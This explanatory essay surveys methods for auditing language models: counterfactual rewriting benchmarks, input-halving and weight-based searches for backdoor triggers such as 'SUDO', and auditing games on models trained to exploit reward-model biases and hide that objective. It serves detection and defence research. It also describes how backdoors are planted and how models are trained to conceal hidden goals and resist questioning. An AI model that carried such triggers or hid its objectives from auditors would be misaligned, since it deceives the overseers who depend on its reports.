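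Masking a word leaves a gap in the text, and changing one number can make it contradict another. A rewriter can repair these problems only if it understands which parts of the text depend on which. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues) tests this understanding with 2,377 short scenarios. A model has to rewrite each scenario as if one event had been different, changing the event's consequences and leaving everything else, including its causes, as it was.

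In one scenario, steel with too much carbon becomes brittle and fractures. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rewrite the text as if the steel had not fractured, and it gave the steel less carbon. In the expected answer, the steel is still brittle but does not fracture, because preventing a fracture does not change how much carbon the steel contains.

The three frontier models averaged 53.94%, with GPT-5.4-Pro at 55.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 52.4%. The much smaller Gemma 27B scored 48.5%. All the models often made the error of changing something that did not depend on the event. In an audit, this error would be an off-target change, such as lowering an applicant's income to account for an added missed payment.

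The scores probably understate how well the models edit. Raghavan and colleagues compared the verdicts of the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, with those of three people on 100 answers. Their published agreement figures imply that a majority of the three people accepted 67 answers, while the judge accepted only 48. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one scenario, parking near a temple fills up early and the narrator left home before sunrise. GPT-5.4-Pro had to make parking plentiful, so it also had the narrator leave later. The benchmark counts this as a mistake because the ceremony was still in the morning, but many readers would assume that the narrator had left early to find a space.

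### Small edits and coherent ones

Another *CoBe* scenario shows why an edit can't always be both minimal and coherent. A surgeon sees a broken thigh bone on a scan and schedules an operation, and the staff prepare the operating room. The task is to have the surgeon recommend physiotherapy instead. If the rewriter changes only the treatment, the staff still prepare the operating room, which physiotherapy doesn't require. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided this by removing the fracture, which makes the recommendation reasonable but describes a different patient. In the expected answer, the fracture remains, and the baffled staff report the recommendation to the hospital's medical board.

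Suppose an auditor wants to know how the choice of treatment affects a model's rating of the surgeon. With the minimal edit, the model may react to the contradiction. In Claude's version, the surgeon has made no mistake. In the expected answer, the rating may fall because of the staff's complaint, since that answer, like LIBERTy's counterfactuals, includes the consequences of the change. To isolate the decision, the auditor could leave the staff out of both versions.

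Wachter and colleagues similarly suggest that, for loans, a change in income be calculated together with a change of career so that the result describes a realistic future. This makes the explanation more believable but moves the edited input further from the original.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses real records from a dataset instead of written edits, and measures the distance between records by the number of features that differ. The paper argues that unconstrained model-written edits may be irrelevant or unnatural, and that changing one concept at a time misses features that act together. Real records are coherent, but the nearest one with a different decision may differ in several features, and then the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

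### What a single flip proves

If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single edit that changes the answer proves that the edited words mattered to that decision. If the edit reverses a rejection, for example, the model would not have rejected an otherwise identical application without those words. That may be enough for an applicant who wants to contest the rejection.

When a model answers partly at random, a search can easily find an edit that seems to change the answer but has no effect. Suppose a model rejects an application 90% of the time, and an auditor tries 20 irrelevant edits, running each once. The chance that at least one gets an approval is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The auditor therefore has to run the original and the approved version many more times before believing the result.

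Even a reliable flip does not reveal the average treatment effect. In the invented audit of 1,000 loan applications, the added sentence turned 60 rejections into approvals and 40 approvals into rejections. An auditor who examines only rejections could find the 60 cases but would miss the other 40, so the sentence would seem only to help applicants.

Counting how often a feature appears across many explanations does not solve this problem, because the count depends on the measure of distance. A search that used a different measure might report the sentence far more often, even though the model's decisions were the same.

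## Backdoor triggers and planted preferences

Searching for the edit that changes a decision should work best on a backdoor, because the trigger decides the outcome almost every time. The search is easier if the auditor already has an input that made the model misbehave, because they can cut the text down until only the trigger remains. Otherwise, they have to think of the trigger first.

### When the input contains the trigger

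Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant with no income, and the application is 64 words long. The auditor keeps the first 32 words, replaces the rest with text from an application that the model handles normally, and runs the model again. If it still misbehaves, the trigger is in the first half. Otherwise, it is probably in the second. Each further test halves the suspect passage again, so six tests in total narrow it from 64 words to one.

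This assumes that the trigger sits in one place. Testing both halves costs one more run per step and shows whether the assumption holds.

| First half kept | Second half kept | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves | Normal | The trigger is in the first half |
| Normal | Misbehaves | The trigger is in the second half |
| Normal | Normal | The cut split the trigger, or each half holds a part of it |
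| Misbehaves | Misbehaves | The trigger occurs twice, or is a property of the whole text, such as its style |

If the cut split a trigger phrase, moving the cut a few words solves the problem. A trigger made of separate parts is harder to find. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes an earlier attack with several trigger words in different parts of a prompt that work only together. The auditor can delete one word at a time from the full text and note which deletions restore normal behaviour, though this takes 64 tests instead of six. Removing any one of the trigger words is enough to disable the attack, just as renaming either "max" or "min" almost eliminated Gemma's coding error.

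Some triggers aren't contained in a single text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers made of short strings scattered over a conversation, so the auditor has to cut up the whole conversation. It also mentions a trigger that consists of fine-tuning the model, which leaves the auditor no text to cut up.

Randomness can also make the search discard the half that contains the trigger. If the trigger works 90% of the time and lies in the tested half at every step, six single runs all give the right answer only 53% of the time. Running each test three times and counting any misbehaviour as a positive result raises this to 99.4%, provided the model never misbehaves without the trigger.

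A defence called ONION also deletes words, but it looks for those whose removal makes the text more natural, as measured by a separate language model. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested it on five backdoors, using equal numbers of inputs with and without the trigger. It classified between 48.9% and 52.7% of them correctly, about the same as guessing. One trigger was "Current year: 2024", which looks unremarkable in a programming request. Halving doesn't depend on how odd the trigger looks, because each test measures the suspect model's own behaviour. But halving only works once someone has noticed the misbehaviour, whereas ONION is meant to screen inputs that nobody suspects.

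Asking the model for its reasons is unreliable here too. Hasan and Hossain summarise an earlier experiment in which backdoored models named the trigger word as the basis for their answer in only about 17% of triggered cases.

### When the auditor has to guess

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied models with eight harmless backdoors, each with a trigger of three unusual words. After "Duende Lagom Boketto", for example, a model continued an English text in German.

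A trigger made of three words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, strings. An auditor who tested 1,000 strings a second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all, and a million guesses would have a 1 in 125 million chance of including the right one. The odds may be somewhat better because training a model on one trigger probably makes similar strings work too, as Khilar (2026) suggests in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. But even with 1,000 working variants, the chance of a million guesses succeeding would be only about 1 in 125,000.

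A rewriter would probably do worse than random guessing at finding a trigger made of three unrelated rare words. It is instructed to change one feature and keep the text natural, so it replaces one religion or job title with another, and natural text almost never contains such a string. A model that proposes features from sample applications is no more likely to suggest one, and if one did appear by accident, a screening step like the one in the loan audit would probably discard the pair as garbled.

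The arithmetic assumes a random choice, but people seldom choose words at random. Most of the words in the study by Bouger and colleagues, including "duende" and "ikigai", appear on popular lists of words that are hard to translate into English. The same auditor could test all 8 million three-word strings from a list of 200 words in a little over two hours, but would first need a reason to think of that list.

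*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes attacks in which the trigger is a writing style or a sentence structure instead of particular words. A rewriter can put the same loan application into 50 styles without changing the facts. A working backdoor changes nearly every decision when its trigger is present, so ten applications per style, or 500 pairs in all, might be enough. If the trigger is a topic, a rewriter can change it just as easily, but a new topic brings many other changes, so the auditor would then have to find out which of them mattered.

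### Feeding a model its own output

Hasan and Hossain tried to reach triggers without guessing them. They fine-tuned six open models so that certain requests produced the name of an attack, such as "data exfiltration", instead of a normal answer. They then started from 20 ordinary requests per model, such as "Tell me a joke", and used each answer as the next input for up to ten steps. The idea is that the text drifts towards whatever the model saw in fine-tuning. They ran the same test on the unmodified models.

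| Model | Chains that set off a backdoor, of 20 | Share of iterations | False alarms in unmodified model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-3 | 10 | 7.0% | 0 |
| Mistral | 7 | 4.3% | 0 |
| Granite-4.0 | 4 | 2.2% | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Hasan and Hossain count this as a success on five of the six models. The Llama result doesn't support that count, because the unmodified model produced more alarms than the backdoored one, and all three were in the surveillance category. One of the false alarms came from a remark about surveillance cameras in a list of uses for image recognition.

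For comparison, they sent each starting request ten times without feeding anything back. Only one of the 120 model-request combinations set off a backdoor. "I lost my credentials can you help" did so on Mistral all ten times. This baseline is weak because ten copies of a joke request explore very little. Sending 200 different ordinary requests would have shown whether the loop itself helps or only the variety of inputs does.

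The method's main attraction is that it needs only text access and a way to recognise malicious output. However, the triggers in this study were requests such as "show my login credentials", and backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data. After training on so many examples about credentials, a model can easily move from a question about Python to one about database passwords, but it should be much less likely to produce an arbitrary trigger string. Bouger and colleagues, by contrast, put each of their triggers in only 1% of the training samples.

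Another way around the guessing problem is to look for the planted output. Hasan and Hossain describe a scanner called BAIT, which relies on the words of a planted response strongly predicting one another even without the trigger. It had an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities, and it is better suited to backdoors with a specific planted response than to those that make a model behave badly in many different ways.

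### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and if it taught the model to watch for a certain token, the weights that read that token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar calculates σ(k), the size of the effect that the weight changes have on that token. Most of this effect has nothing to do with a backdoor, because the values of σ in two unrelated clean models, fine-tuned from the same base, have a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

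z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of the same quantity among clean fine-tuned models. The method reports the token with the highest z, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

One test model answered questions about capital cities correctly, but agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested when the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test. Those 14 models share only six trigger phrases, since Khilar trained several models on each. They also have fewer than 400 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to large models.

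Knowing one word of the trigger greatly shortens an auditor's search for the rest. If the trigger is known to have two words, there are only about 100,000 ways to complete it, which would take 100 seconds to test at the earlier rate. If it has three random words, 7.5 billion possibilities remain, which would take 87 days to test, compared with 4,000 years if no word were known. The auditor can insert each candidate into ordinary inputs and compare the decisions, as in any paired test.

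The method requires the suspect model's weights, its base model, and about half a dozen clean fine-tuned versions of that base. An outside auditor of a commercial model would have none of these. Khilar also shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor, so a clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe. Methods that run the model also have a mixed record. Khilar reports that one scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms, but that in an earlier competition, searches guided by the model's gradients recovered only about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as sampling sentences at random.

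### Training a model to name its trigger

Shen and colleagues tried to make backdoored models report their own triggers. Before any special training, the models could not do this, and the best of five guesses scored close to zero. Each guess's score was the number of words it shared with the true trigger, divided by the number of words in either.

They then fine-tuned each model on reversed copies of its training examples, so that it learned to predict the request from the response. Next they used reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, the researchers added it to ten requests, and the model earned a higher reward the more often the trigger caused misbehaviour, with a bonus for shorter triggers. For a backdoor with the trigger "SUDO", which made a model comply with harmful requests, an early guess was "fake weight loss drug". A later guess contained "SUDO" and irrelevant text,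 and the model eventually produced the word alone.

After this training, scores on the five backdoors ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten repeated characters, where the model found that five were enough to activate the backdoor. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far more than Khilar's.

The auditor must be able to train the model, know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and have the fine-tuning data. Needing the data makes the result less impressive, because 10% to 20% of the examples contained the trigger. An auditor with the "SUDO" data could pick out the harmful requests that received helpful answers and see which word they had in common. Self-report may be more useful for another of the five backdoors, because its training examples all looked harmless.

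The model trained to write insecure code also proposed many phrases that made its code vulnerable even though nobody had planted them. These phrases are decision factors that a developer would want to know about, but they are not evidence of an attack.

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. When Bouger and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the trigger that switched its output to German, the trigger for French also stopped working. They suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and later remove them, hoping this would also remove an attacker's. But the two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others.

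### The right rewrite in the wrong context

Some planted behaviours appear whenever a certain ordinary subject comes up, without a secret phrase. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model of this kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Kocher, West and colleagues explain in *Diff Mining* (2026) that the biases are false beliefs planted in the model, and that real reward models need not have them.

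According to one of the invented biases, reward models give higher scores to Spanish responses that contain a colour word. Suppose a real reward model did this, adding 1 point for a colour word in Spanish and nothing in other languages. An auditor who suspects a preference for colour words has a rewriter change "the car" to "the red car" in an English response. The rewrite is perfect, and the score stays the same. Over a mixed set of responses, the average effect is

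share of Spanish responses × effect in Spanish.

Suppose a planted preference changes the score by 1 point, but only for Spanish responses. If 2% of the responses are Spanish, the average effect is 0.02 points. If other differences between the two versions make the score gap vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the auditor needs about 10,000 pairs for that average to reach two standard errors. About 200 of those pairs would be Spanish, and among them the standard error of the 1-point effect would be only 0.07. The evidence would be overwhelming, but only if the auditor analyzed the languages separately. The preference for list formatting that Wang and colleagues found in a real reward model was similarly easy to miss outside how-to guides.

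Kocher and colleagues found the same dependence on context when they examined a public copy of the auditing-game model. Their method compares a fine-tuned model with its base model on ordinary text. At each position, it selects the tokens whose next-token scores have risen most, then counts how often each token is selected. With their recommended settings, the method covers the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic", and matched at least a third of the 52 biases. Colour words appeared when they used Spanish or multilingual text, and school mathematics problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

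The method needs the base model and the scores of both models, but not their activations. The researchers matched the tokens to an existing list of biases. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate" and still have to work out that the bias concerns recipes. That is a much easier problem for a rewriter, which could vary the dish, wording and language of a request while the auditor counts how often chocolate appears.

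### What the auditing teams found

In the original game, four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. To win, a team had to identify the objective behind the model's odd behaviour, which was to please reward models. Listing some of the oddities was not enough. Three teams succeeded. They used sparse autoencoders to examine the model's internal features, tested its behaviour, and searched its training data. The fourth team failed; it could query the model but had neither its weights nor its training data.

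Two methods that need only queries did produce clues. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In the other, it continues a text about an assistant with strange habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and explains their cause. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the first method revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples from the original model, and the second in 11.4%. In their own version, the public copy that Kocher and colleagues used, both rates fell to almost zero after the model was trained to resist questioning. The second method also requires the auditor to have already noticed a strange habit.

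AI agents have since played the same game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Success again depended on interpretability tools and searches of the training data. Anthropic used this game to develop the agents as well as to test them, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

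Methods that only query the model did better in a larger test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The rate rose to 58.0% when a second language model wrote varied opening texts for the audited model to continue, which was higher than with any tool that read or changed activations.

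The choice of scenarios again affected what the agent found. When it could also read transcripts from PETRI, which used a standard set of 106 scenarios, it identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the transcripts. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. The varied opening texts helped mostly with models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents describing it. The benefit largely disappeared for models that had learned the behaviour from examples and were then trained, by the stronger of two methods, to conceal it.
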